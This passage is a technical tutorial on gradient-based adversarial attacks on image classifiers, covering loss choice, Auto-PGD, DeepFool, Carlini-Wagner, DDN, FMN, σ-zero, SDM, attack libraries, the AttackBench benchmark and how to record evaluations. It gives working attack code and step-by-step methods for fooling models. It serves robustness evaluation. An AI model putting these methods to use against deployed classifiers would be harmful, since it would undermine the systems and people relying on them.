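Suppose a model gives four classes the logits (5, 3, 1, 0), and the first class is the true one. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves the prediction unchanged, but not all the losses:

| Loss | At (5, 3, 1, 0) | At (50, 30, 10, 0) | Weight on each logit's gradient at (5, 3, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 0.149 | 0.000000002 | −0.138, +0.117, +0.016, +0.006 |
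| CW | −2 | −20 | −1, +1, 0, 0 |
| DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.125, +0.25, −0.125, 0 |

The cross-entropy gradient almost vanishes. In PyTorch's default single precision, the rounding described in the previous section already removes the term that should lower the true class's logit. A tiny term that raises the runner-up's logit remains, but it also rounds to zero if the logits grow by another factor of 10.

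Multiplying the logits by 10 makes the CW loss and its gradient ten times larger, which doesn't affect a sign step, though Croce and Hein point out that a sufficiently extreme scale could still cause numerical trouble. The DLR loss doesn't change, because the factor of 10 cancels. Its denominator also makes the attack lower the third-largest logit, which favours points where the label is about to change because the top two logits are close together and well above the rest.

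DLR needs at least three classes because its denominator uses the third-largest logit. A two-class model, such as the three-feature classifier in the earlier examples, doesn't have one. Using the second-largest logit instead would not help, because the numerator and denominator would have the same magnitude. The loss would be −1 for every correctly classified input and +1 for every misclassified one, with a zero gradient on both sides of the boundary.

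The targeted version has a similar problem. If the target t is the third-ranked class and the model is right, dividing z_t − z_y by z_π1 − z_π3 always gives −1. Croce and Hein therefore use z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2 as the denominator, so targeted DLR needs at least four classes.

Both untargeted losses take only a few lines:

```python
def cw_loss(z, y):
    true = z.gather(1, y[:, None]).squeeze(1)
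    rival = z.scatter(1, y[:, None], float("-inf")).amax(dim=1)
    return rival - true

def dlr_loss(z, y):
    top = z.sort(dim=1, descending=True).values
    return cw_loss(z, y) / (top[:, 0] - top[:, 2] + 1e-12)
```

Either loss can replace `F.cross_entropy` in the PGD loop from the previous section. `best_loss` should then start at minus infinity instead of −1, because the CW loss can be far below −1.

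### How much the loss changes the result

Croce and Hein tested the effect of logit scale on a CIFAR-10 model from a 2019 paper by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided the model's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss each time, with ε = 0.031 and 1,000 test images. Dividing the logits changes no prediction, so the true robust accuracy is the same in all four cases. With the original logits, almost every entry of the input gradient was zero and the attack barely worked, but dividing the logits made the same attack far more effective.

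Changing the loss has a similar effect. The model labels 81.30% of the full test set correctly. Under Auto-PGD, an attack described below, its robust accuracy was 79.67% with cross-entropy and 44.50% with DLR. For another CIFAR-10 model, by Pang and colleagues, it was 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.49% with DLR. The DLR runs had five random restarts and the cross-entropy runs had none, but restarts are unlikely to explain such large gaps.

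On models without this problem, the choice of loss matters much less. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model kept 44.75% accuracy under attack with cross-entropy and 46.03% with DLR, so cross-entropy was slightly stronger there. Cross-entropy also did best against most of the randomised models that Croce and Hein tested. If a model's output varies from run to run, an adversarial example just past the boundary may fail on the next run. But cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the true class after the label has flipped.

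An attacker can also aim at one wrong class at a time. Croce and Hein ran targeted DLR towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes and compared it with five random restarts of the untargeted version. Outside MNIST, the targeted attack gave the lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models. On one model, robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. This is plausibly because the untargeted loss always pushes towards the wrong class that currently scores highest, which may not be the easiest to reach within the budget. On MNIST, the untargeted attack was usually better.

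### How Auto-PGD chooses its step size

With a fixed step size, PGD faces a trade-off. Large steps cross the allowed region quickly but jump over good points, while small steps climb reliably but may never leave a poor area. Auto-PGD begins with large steps and halves them when progress slows, so the user chooses only the number of steps. Croce and Hein's procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a first step of 2ε and project the result back into the budget. Under L-infinity, 2ε is the full width of each pixel's allowed range.
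2. From then on, take an ordinary projected step to a trial point u, then move to x⁽ᵏ⁾ + 0.75(u − x⁽ᵏ⁾) + 0.25(x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) and project again. The last term is momentum, which carries over a quarter of the previous move.
3. After every step, store the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At preset checkpoints, decide whether to halve the step size.
5. After halving it, continue from the stored best point instead of the current one.

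On the three-feature classifier, the first step takes any random start to the best corner, while the PGD run in the previous section needed six steps.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. A 100-step run has checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If the attack halves the step size at all eight, the final step size is ε/128. In a longer run, the attack explores for more steps before it settles, so the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

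Auto-PGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of two conditions holds. The first is that fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, which means fewer than 17 of 22 at the first checkpoint. The second is that the attack did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint and has found no new best loss since then. The second condition catches a cycle in which the loss rises on most steps, drops sharply and starts again, which would pass the 75% test without making progress.

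In 2020 Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models that defenders had built to resist L-infinity attacks. The versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, with or without momentum, and every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. The strongest PGD version overall used momentum and a step of ε/4. Average robust accuracies were:

| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | Auto-PGD | Models on which Auto-PGD beat all six PGD versions |
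|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

Replacing PGD with Auto-PGD lowered the average by one or two points, while replacing cross-entropy with DLR in Auto-PGD lowered it by more than five points. Most of that gain probably comes from a minority of models on which cross-entropy fails badly. CW was almost as good as DLR on average, but on individual models it was up to 21 points worse and never more than five points better. On models built to resist L2 attacks, the three losses gave nearly the same results.

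Auto-PGD did worse than PGD mostly on models where PGD worked best with the extreme step of 2ε. Croce and Hein think these defences distort the loss so much that following the gradient closely doesn't help, and that PGD with such large steps acts as a partly informed random search. Auto-PGD also overestimated the robustness of a classifier with discontinuous output. With the DLR loss, it left the classifier's accuracy under attack at 32%, while a gradient-free random search reduced it to 20%.

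### DeepFool and the nearest linear boundary

A minimum-norm attack finds a separate distance for each image. An evaluator can draw the whole security evaluation curve from one run, because the robust accuracy at any ε is the share of images whose distance is larger than ε. A fixed-budget attack has to run again for each ε.

DeepFool, the iterative attack from the first section, relies on a formula that is exact for linear models. If f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest L2 move to the boundary is

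r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂²

For the three-feature classifier, f(x) = 0.55 and ‖w‖₂² = 5.25, which gives exactly the L2 perturbation in the first section's table. The L-infinity perturbation changes every feature by |f(x)|/‖w‖₁ and also matches the table.

On a deep network, DeepFool applies this formula repeatedly, with the gradient at the current point in place of w. With two classes, this is Newton's method for finding a root. With more than two, each iteration estimates the distance to every other class as the logit gap divided by the length of the gradient difference, then moves to the nearest estimated boundary. Because the procedure tends to end on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the input across.

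DeepFool updates only the current point. Each step takes the shortest path from that point, not from the original image, to the estimated decision boundary, and the attack stops at the first wrong label. If a small gradient makes a step too long, no later step moves the point back towards the original image.

In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that this weakness was most serious on models trained to resist attacks. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, DeepFool's successful perturbations had an average L2 length of 4.96, against 1.84 for Rony and colleagues' attack. At an L2 budget of 1.5, the model's measured robust accuracy was 93.1% under DeepFool but 69.9% under Rony and colleagues' attack. But on an undefended ImageNet model, DeepFool had the smallest median perturbation of any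 attack they tried, although it failed on 1.5% of the images.

### Weighing distance against misclassification

The Carlini-Wagner attack includes the size of the perturbation in the function it minimises:

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ)

For an untargeted attack, f is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, or zero once the model misclassifies the input. The constant c sets how much causing a misclassification matters relative to keeping the perturbation small.

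In the hand-worked classifier, f is the margin m, and while m is positive the minimum lies at δ = −(c/2)·w, so c controls the perturbation's length. With c = 0.1, the attack settles at a perturbation of length 0.115, where the margin is still 0.29, and more steps will not flip the label. The attack reaches the boundary only when c is at least 0.21, and the perturbation then has the correct length of 0.240.

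For a linear model, any larger c gives the same minimum. In a deep network, a large c makes the first steps reduce f as fast as possible while doing little to limit distance, and the search can end in a poor local minimum. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that on MNIST the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when c was above 1, but with larger perturbations.

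The attack therefore runs many times on each image, using a binary search to find the smallest c that works. The original comparison of loss functions used 20 values of c, with 10,000 gradient steps for each. For 70% of images, the smallest working c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one found, and for 98% it was within 30%. No single value of c suits all images. Rony and colleagues found that the best c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵.

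Each gradient step updates a variable v instead of the pixels, and each pixel equals (tanh(v) + 1)/2, so it always lies between 0 and 1 without clipping. Clipping the pixels after each step can disrupt optimisers whose updates depend on earlier steps, such as Adam, which this attack uses. If the clipping is inside the loss instead, a pixel that has gone past its limit has zero gradient, so the optimiser gets no signal to move it back.

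The comparison also showed why f should use logits. Two candidates measured the gap between the target class and the highest-scoring other class, one in probabilities and the other in logits. With randomly chosen target classes, the logit version succeeded every time, while the probability version succeeded in 44% to 74% of cases, depending on how the code kept the pixels in range. Along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost steadily, but its probability stays nearly flat and then climbs steeply. With probabilities, a value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the boundary.

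### Changing the budget during the attack

Decoupled direction and norm (DDN), the attack by Rony and colleagues, does away with c. It keeps a current perturbation length, ε, and adjusts it according to whether the latest point fools the model. In each iteration the attack:

1. computes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, scales it to a set length and adds it to δ;
2. lowers ε by 5% if the current point is adversarial and raises it by 5% if not;
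3. rescales δ to have length ε exactly, and clips the pixels.

DDN uses the gradient only to set the perturbation's direction and the model's label only to set its length. If rounding has made the gradient exactly zero, DDN has no direction in which to move the input.

On the three-feature classifier, the direction is right from the first step, so only the length has to change. DDN starts at ε = 1, rises to 1.05, and then shrinks by 5% at a time, reaching 0.250 at iteration 29. The next reduction takes ε to 0.237, just short of the boundary, and it then alternates between the two sides. Each pair of moves multiplies ε by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the search can try lengths less than 5% apart. By iteration 59 the best length is 0.2405, within 0.2% of the true minimum.

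For 1,000 ImageNet images, 100 iterations of DDN took about ten minutes, while the full Carlini-Wagner attack took more than 35 hours. DDN's successful perturbations were also smaller, with an average L2 norm of 0.38 against 0.47. DDN failed on 0.4% of the images, but succeeded on all of them when Rony and colleagues ran it for 300 iterations. On MNIST, Carlini-Wagner found slightly smaller perturbations, averaging 1.40 against 1.42 for DDN with 1,000 iterations.

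DDN works only for L2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, attribute this to the third step, which stretches every perturbation to length ε. This stops the attack from exploring points closer to the image and does the most harm under norms that favour sparse changes. Their fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) shortens perturbations longer than ε and leaves shorter ones unchanged. It also replaces cross-entropy with the logit difference and works with the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms.

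Each FMN iteration updates ε and then δ. Until the attack finds its first adversarial example, it sets ε to the current perturbation's size plus an estimate of the remaining distance to the boundary. Like DeepFool, it estimates this distance by dividing the logit difference by the size of the gradient. On the three-feature classifier, the first estimate is correct for both L2 and L-infinity. After the first success, FMN lowers ε by a small percentage whenever the current point is adversarial and raises it whenever it is not. Unlike DDN's 5%, this percentage shrinks during the run, which damps the oscillation. FMN then updates δ with a normal projected gradient step within the new ε.

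FMN often came within 10% of its final result in fewer than 100 steps. Pintor and colleagues compared it with PGD on two ImageNet models, giving each attack 1,000 queries and choosing the settings for both on 20 separate images. At fixed perturbation budgets, FMN fooled the models more often in five of six comparisons and equally often in the sixth. On ResNet18 with a very small L-infinity budget, for example, FMN succeeded on 55.2% of images and PGD on 51.0%.

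FMN did worse on some robust models. On one MNIST network trained for provable robustness, its median L2 perturbation was 0.94, while DDN found a smaller one of 0.79. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images mislead the first steps. They suggest averaging the gradient over several randomly shifted copies of the input. The attack can also start from an image that the model already misclassifies, so that it begins at the boundary and works back towards the original. *HO-FMN* (2024), a method for tuning FMN's settings, starts with ε at infinity so that the first steps can explore without constraint.

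### Changing as few features as possible

The L0 norm counts the features that an attack changes, so its gradient is zero or undefined. The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack avoids differentiating it by running the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, it freezes the pixel that contributed least to the result, and it stops when the L2 attack no longer succeeds. FMN instead projects the perturbation δ, keeping only the ε entries that are largest in magnitude.

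Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth function:

Σ_i δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.3 contributes 0.989 to this sum, almost as much as a full count of 1, while a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. The attack minimises a loss based on the logit difference plus a sparsity term, which is this sum divided by the number of features. Once the model misclassifies the input, the loss has zero gradient and only the sparsity term affects the updates.

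When Cinà and colleagues removed every component except the smooth count, the attack changed every feature by a small amount. Each iteration therefore ends by setting to zero every change smaller than a threshold τ, which starts at 0.3. The attack raises τ slightly if the current point is adversarial, to make the solution sparser, and lowers it slightly otherwise. It also scales each gradient so that its largest entry is 1, and reduces the step size from 1 towards zero over the run.

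On the three-feature classifier, the first three iterations are:

| Iteration | δ after the step and clipping | δ after applying τ | Margin | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.60, +0.50, −0.25) | (−0.60, +0.50, 0) | −1.15 | 2 |
| 2 | (−0.02, −0.40, 0) | (0, −0.40, 0) | 0.95 | 1 |
| 3 | (−0.60, +0.11, −0.25) | (−0.60, 0, 0) | −0.65 | 1 |

The first iteration fools the model by changing two features. In the second, only the sparsity term acts, and the perturbation no longer fools the model. The third finds a solution that changes one feature, which is the minimum. The change to that feature is far larger than it needs to be, but the L0 norm measures only how many features change.

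Cinà and colleagues ran σ-zero with the same settings on 18 models. On one robust CIFAR-10 model, it changed a median of 11 of each image's 3,072 values, compared with 26 for FMN and 16 for the closest competitor, an attack that starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary. On a robust ImageNet model, that competitor took 205 seconds per image, while σ-zero took under three.

Finding the true L0 minimum is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general. σ-zero can select the wrong set of features, so its results are upper bounds on that minimum. On one CIFAR-10 model, with 50 values to change, a fixed-budget attack fooled the model on 84.6% of images and σ-zero on 82.7%.

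### Changing the loss in stages

SDM (sequential difference maximization), a white-box attack from May 2026, again works within a fixed budget and focuses on the choice of loss. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that loss alone is a poor way to choose PGD's best point, because a correctly classified input can have a higher cross-entropy loss than a misclassified one. In one of the paper's examples, a failed attempt had a loss of 1.196, while a successful one within the same budget had a loss of 1.057.

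To see how often this happens, they attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and found 190 images on which the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded and PGD failed. PGD's failed attempts had a higher average cross-entropy loss than the successful ones. SDM failed on only 20 of these images.

SDM's goal is to maximise P_τ − P_y, where P_y is the true class's probability and P_τ is the highest probability of any other class. It works towards this in stages, each of which starts where the previous one ended:

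- The first stage only lowers P_y.
- While the attack is still failing, the second stage in effect climbs P_τ − P_y itself.
- Each later stage n climbs (P_τ − P_y)/(P_τ − P₍ₙ₎), where P₍ₙ₎ is the n-th largest probability. Lowering P₍ₙ₎ raises this ratio and leaves more probability for the strongest rival.

The formula changes slightly once the label flips, so that later steps keep pushing in the same direction. Apart from the loss, every step is an ordinary PGD step of fixed size. A run of 500 steps has four cycles of five stages, with 25 steps in each stage. The published algorithm returns its last point instead of the best one, so it could discard an earlier success.

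The main tests used two networks, ResNet-34 and WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet. Liu and colleagues trained each network with four forms of adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. With ε = 8/255, SDM's average success rate was 3.9 to 4.6 percentage points higher than Auto-PGD's, depending on the network and dataset. Both attacks took 500 steps in total, but Auto-PGD split them into ten runs of 50. Under an L2 budget of 1.0, the gain was about five points. On six ImageNet models, including several transformers, the gain averaged 1.2 points with 100 steps.

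SDM's gain over Auto-PGD varied with the training method. On the ResNet-34 with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, SDM succeeded on 58.79% of images and Auto-PGD on 57.28%. With another method, MART, the figures were 54.43% and 49.37%. The Carlini-Wagner attack reached 53.70% on the MART model, so Auto-PGD's loss probably caused much of its shortfall there. AutoAttack, an ensemble that includes Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, beat SDM by an average of 0.25 points in the CIFAR tests but needed five to seven times as much computation.

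SDM's advantage disappeared at some large budgets. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 16/255, Auto-PGD succeeded on 92.93% of images and SDM on 92.63%. Auto-PGD also led at 20/255 and 24/255. The differences are small because nearly every model fails almost completely at those budgets.

SDM's reliance on probabilities may be a more serious weakness. If a model's logits are very large, the gradient of P_y rounds to zero, as the gradient of cross-entropy does, so the first stage should stall on a model like the one in the logit-rescaling experiment. All but one of the models in Liu and colleagues' main and ImageNet tests were trained for robustness, so the results provide little evidence of how well SDM works on extremely confident models. An evaluator could check for this problem by dividing the logits by a constant and running the attack again.

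## Do attack libraries give the same answer?

Most evaluators use attacks from a library, whose defaults set the loss, the step size and the number of restarts unless the user changes them. Attacks of the same name from two libraries can therefore give different robust accuracies for the same model. If both attacks stay within the perturbation budget, the lower figure is closer to the model's true robust accuracy, because each measured value is an upper bound on it.

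### Six libraries that work with PyTorch

The libraries differ in how they accept a model and what input they expect. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) counts the attacks in five of the six libraries and does not cover AdvLib.

| Library | How the user supplies the model | Data | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox | `PyTorchModel(net, bounds=(0, 1))` | tensors within the stated bounds | 55 |
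| Torchattacks | the network itself | tensors from 0 to 1 | 34 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | `PyTorchClassifier`, with a loss, input shape and number of classes | NumPy arrays | 74 |
| CleverHans | any function that returns logits | tensors | 18 |
| AdvLib | the network itself | tensors from 0 to 1 | not counted |
| SecML-Torch | `BasePyTorchClassifier(net)` | a data loader, returned as a new data loader | 5 |

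The counts are only a rough guide because Foolbox has separate classes for the same attack under different norms, and ART also includes data poisoning and model theft attacks, which are not covered here.

Foolbox works natively with PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, according to PyPI, Python's package index. It measures the perturbation budget ε in the units of the model's input bounds, so 8/255 with bounds of 0 and 1 is the same budget as 8 with bounds of 0 and 255. ART covers the most kinds of model. IBM Research says ART supports PyTorch, TensorFlow, scikit-learn, XGBoost and several other libraries.

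Torchattacks is the simplest to call, but it requires the model to return a single vector of class scores per image, so a network that returns a dictionary or several outputs needs an adapter. Kim's sample code for PGD takes two steps of 4/255 with no random start, which is far too weak for an evaluation. If the user doesn't pass the true labels, CleverHans uses the model's own predictions. When the model already misclassifies an image, the attack then moves the image away from the wrong label and may correct the prediction.

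AdvLib, short for Adversarial Library, is strong in minimum-norm attacks, including DDN and FMN. SecML-Torch has its own versions of PGD, FMN and DDN and runs other attacks through Foolbox or AdvLib. Its documentation describes tools for tracking an attack's progress and for combining several attacks by taking the worst case for each image.

### One PGD attack through three backends

Because SecML-Torch can hand the same attack to different libraries, it makes a direct comparison easy. In this code, which condenses an example from SecML-Torch's tutorial, `model` is a wrapped CIFAR-10 network and `loader` supplies the test images:

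```python
from secmlt.metrics.classification import Accuracy
from secmlt.adv.evasion.pgd import PGD
from secmlt.adv.evasion.perturbation_models import LpPerturbationModels
from secmlt.adv.backends import Backends

for backend in (Backends.NATIVE, Backends.FOOLBOX, Backends.ADVLIB):
    extra = {"loss_function": "ce"} if backend == Backends.ADVLIB else {}
    attack = PGD(backend=backend, perturbation_model=LpPerturbationModels.LINF,
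                 epsilon=0.1, step_size=0.02, num_steps=5,
                 random_start=False, **extra)
    print(backend, Accuracy()(model, attack(model, loader)).item())
```

The tutorial uses five images, all of which the network labels correctly. It then runs a targeted version that tries to turn every image into a dog, with ε = 0.2 and ten steps. The printed results are:

| Backend | Robust accuracy, untargeted | Success rate, targeted |
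|---|---|---|
| Native | 0% | 100% |
| Foolbox | 20% | 20% |
| AdvLib | 0% | 100% |

PGD without a random start is deterministic, so three faithful implementations with the same loss and settings should return almost identical images. In the targeted run, however, the Foolbox backend failed on four images that the other two backends altered enough for the model to classify them as dogs. The cause could lie in Foolbox or in how SecML-Torch passes settings to it. The settings also leave no margin, because a pixel reaches the edge of the 0.1 budget only if all five steps of 0.02 move it in the same direction.

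The Foolbox figure of 20% robust accuracy is an overestimate, because attacks from the other two backends made the classifier misclassify every image. Five images are too few to rank the backends.

### How AttackBench scores an attack

AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, makes this kind of comparison across 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from the attacks' original code and from six libraries (Foolbox, Torchattacks, ART, CleverHans, AdvLib and DeepRobust). Code that supports three norms counts as three implementations. The team ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models and 35 of them on four ImageNet models, which makes 650 runs, although the paper reports 815. Each dataset had one undefended model, and the other models had various defences. The tests used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 images from ImageNet.

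Each attack may make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward and backward passes. This allows 1,000 steps of ordinary PGD. A wrapper around the model counts the passes and, once an attack reaches the limit, returns only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the code finishes normally but makes no more progress. The wrapper also keeps the best adversarial example found so far, so an implementation isn't penalized for returning its last point instead of its best.

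AttackBench compares perturbation sizes, which a fixed-budget attack doesn't minimise. The benchmark therefore runs such an attack up to ten times to search for the smallest ε that works. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has a range that contains this value, then narrows the range by binary search. The runs share the 2,000 passes.

The score, called optimality, compares two security evaluation curves. One belongs to the attack under test. The other belongs to a composite attack that uses, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found. Let ρ be the model's ordinary accuracy and ε₀ the smallest budget at which the composite attack fools the model on every image. If A and A* are the areas under the two curves between 0 and ε₀, then

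optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

An attack that always matches the composite scores 1, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0. The rankings use each attack's average score over all models for a dataset.

Suppose a model labels four images correctly, and the smallest known perturbations are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Then ε₀ is 0.4, and A* is the average of the four sizes, 0.25. Another attack finds perturbations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for the first three images and fails on the last. The failure counts as 0.4, so A is 0.275, and the optimality is (0.4 − 0.275)/(0.4 − 0.25), or 83%.

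The score depends heavily on the hardest image. If the last image needed a perturbation of 4 instead of 0.4, the same attack with the same mistakes would score 99%. A few very robust images can therefore make a mediocre attack look nearly optimal. The composite also reflects only the best results so far, so a new attack can lower every existing score.

### The leading attacks

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
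|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | Auto-PGD, 98.0% |
| L2 | DDN and Auto-PGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| L-infinity | targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6% | targeted Auto-PGD, 99.2% |

PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the weight on misclassification as it runs, while the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for that weight in separate runs. Targeted Auto-PGD aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

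L0 is the only norm with a clear winner, and FMN comes second with 85.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.5% on ImageNet. Under the other norms, several attacks come within a few points of the leader, and speed may matter more. For L1 on ImageNet, Auto-PGD beat PDPGD by 0.7 points but took three times as long. Nearly all the leaders normalise the gradient, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size.

Members of the AttackBench team also designed σ-zero and DDN, two of the winning attacks. The code is public, so others can check the results.

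### Large gaps between versions of one attack

Under L1 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute the lower score to the number of random starts, which is five by default in ART and one in the original. The extra starts use up passes at a single value of ε, so the attack reaches its pass limit before the search can try smaller values.

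This comparison exaggerates the effect of the setting. The 90.9% comes from a version of Auto-PGD that Croce and Hein designed for L1. AdvLib also has the ordinary version, whose scores on the five models average about 81%, still far above ART's. The penalty for restarts also depends on the benchmark's rules, since five starts can only help in an evaluation at one fixed ε with no cap on passes.

Two good implementations differed even more on ImageNet. Under L-infinity, AdvLib's Auto-PGD scored 97.0% and the original code scored 39.1%. Under L2, they scored 95.9% and 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues note that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default and the original uses cross-entropy, but they did not rerun either version with the other's loss.

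Something besides the loss, either in the original code or in how the benchmark runs it, probably contributes to the difference. With the same two defaults on CIFAR-10, the original code did slightly better under L-infinity, at 97.5% against about 96%. Foolbox's basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps, also maximizes cross-entropy, yet it scored 98.0% on the same ImageNet models.

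The results of Torchattacks' Auto-PGD depended on batch size. When the benchmark ran the attack under L-infinity on batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images, it made one forward pass and no backward passes. Its only "successes" were images the models already misclassified. On batches of a single image, the same code scored 98.5% and tied for first place. A user who saw only the first result might have concluded that the models were perfectly robust.

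In the benchmark's detailed results, the failed runs have optimality scores of 56% to 66%, although by the formula an attack that fools no new image should score zero. Readers can spot failed runs by checking the success rate beside each score, because a working attack with no limit on ε should succeed on nearly every image.

Some faults are easier to notice than poor defaults, which still produce plausible numbers. Foolbox's L0 version of FMN crashed during its projection step, and Torchattacks' DeepFool crashed on certain labels when it processed images in batches.

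### How far the rankings apply

AttackBench ran every attack untargeted and, with few exceptions, at its default settings. This is a fair test of what users get without tuning an attack, but it can't show how well the attack would perform after tuning. Changing one parameter may be enough to improve a low score. All the models classify images, so the rankings may not hold for malware detectors or other systems whose inputs follow different rules. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises users to audit an implementation before relying on it.

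The leaderboard offers little newer evidence. In August 2025 the AttackBench website still gave the original totals of 102 implementations and 815 comparisons. The team has since turned the benchmark into a Python package, which had reached version 1.0.9 by June 2026. *AttackBenchLib* (Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues) lists one attack that the original study didn't test, SuperDeepFool, but gives no new ranking.

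The package makes it easier to compare implementations, because every attack receives a model that takes images with pixel values from 0 to 1 and returns logits. Installing all the libraries together is harder, because DeepRobust works only with Python 3.9 and an old version of the numerical library SciPy, and users have to install AdvLib from its GitHub repository.

### Which libraries still receive updates

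In a study published in August 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues examined 28 open-source robustness tools on GitHub. They counted a tool as active if its main branch had changed in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five tools were active: ART, SecML-Torch, SecML-Malware, ASTRA-RL and LLMart. Another 22 were inactive, and one had been archived by its owner. Torchattacks, CleverHans and AutoAttack had not changed since 2023, and Foolbox had not changed since 2024.

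Popularity was a poor guide to maintenance. CleverHans had more than 6,400 GitHub stars, the most of any tool in the study, but was inactive. The median tool stayed active for about three years, though the study gives both 3.39 and 2.89 years.

Owotogbe and colleagues caution that inactive code may still work. A finished attack needs few changes, since the mathematics of PGD stays the same. The risk is that a new version of PyTorch can break an old library or change its behaviour. One quick test is to run the library on the three-feature classifier from the earlier sections, with the cross-entropy loss. An L-infinity attack should fail at ε = 0.15 and succeed at 0.16.

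Later records show little change for most of the libraries:

- SecML-Torch had reached version 1.4 by April 2026.
- depscope.dev, which tracks software packages, still showed version 3.3.4 of Foolbox, from March 2024, as the latest in May 2026.
- For ART, pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page gave version 1.20.1, from July 2025, as the latest in June 2026. OpenTrain, a site that tracks research code, dated the last change to 12 December 2025, so by then ART was itself close to the study's 180-day limit.
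- Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages, records a single packaged release of AdvLib, from October 2024.

An old release can also be a security risk. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page lists a critical vulnerability in ART versions up to 1.20.1. A component of ART's support for Kubeflow, a system for managing machine-learning jobs, loads model files unsafely, so a malicious file could run code on the evaluator's machine. The flaw is not in the attacks themselves.

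### What to record

The name of an attack and its ε are not enough to reproduce a result. Even the name can mislead: according to Safety CLI's release notes, Foolbox's "AdamPGD" attacks did not use the Adam optimiser until version 3.3.3 fixed the bug. Written descriptions can be wrong as well. The text of SecML-Torch's tutorial gives ten steps for the untargeted attack, but the code runs five. An evaluator should therefore keep the code that actually ran, together with:

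- the library's exact release or commit, and the versions of PyTorch and other dependencies;
- the model's weights and preprocessing, and the test images, identified by index or by a hash of their contents;
- the norm, ε and the pixel scale;
- the loss, step size, number of steps, random starts, random seed and batch size, including any left at their defaults;
- the number of forward and backward passes the attack actually made, which would have exposed the failed Torchattacks runs.

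Owotogbe and colleagues would add the date of the run, the tool's known limitations and whether it was maintained at the time. They also recommend saving the software environment, for example as a container, in case the library later changes or disappears.

The adversarial images are the most useful thing to save, because anyone can then confirm the errors without installing the attack library. The evaluator should save them as floating-point numbers, because rounding to 8-bit values can shift each pixel by up to half a brightness level and undo a very small perturbation. If the threat model assumes an ordinary 8-bit image file, the evaluator should round the images before the final test. Saved images can confirm only the attack's successes, so anyone checking its failures has to run the attack again and needs the full settings.

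## What does a full evaluation involve, and what does it find?

Every attack misses some adversarial examples that another would find, so an evaluation runs several attacks and combines their results. Many researchers now use the same combination, AutoAttack, which lets them compare defences from different papers.

### From threat model to curve

An evaluation has five steps:

1. State the threat model, for example an untargeted white-box attacker who may change each pixel by up to 8/255.
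2. Choose the test images before running any attack. These can be the whole test set or a random sample of it.
3. Run several attacks that use different losses and different ways of searching. Many restarts of a single attack tend to miss the same adversarial examples.
4. For each image, keep the most damaging result, and confirm it on the real model.
5. Repeat at several budgets and report the security evaluation curve, along with the ordinary accuracy and the number of passes through the model.

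The fourth step often lowers the result a good deal. Suppose a model labels five images correctly, and an evaluator runs three attacks on each:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fooled | fooled | correct | fooled |
| 2 | correct | fooled | correct | fooled |
| 3 | fooled | correct | correct | fooled |
| 4 | correct | correct | fooled | fooled |
| 5 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
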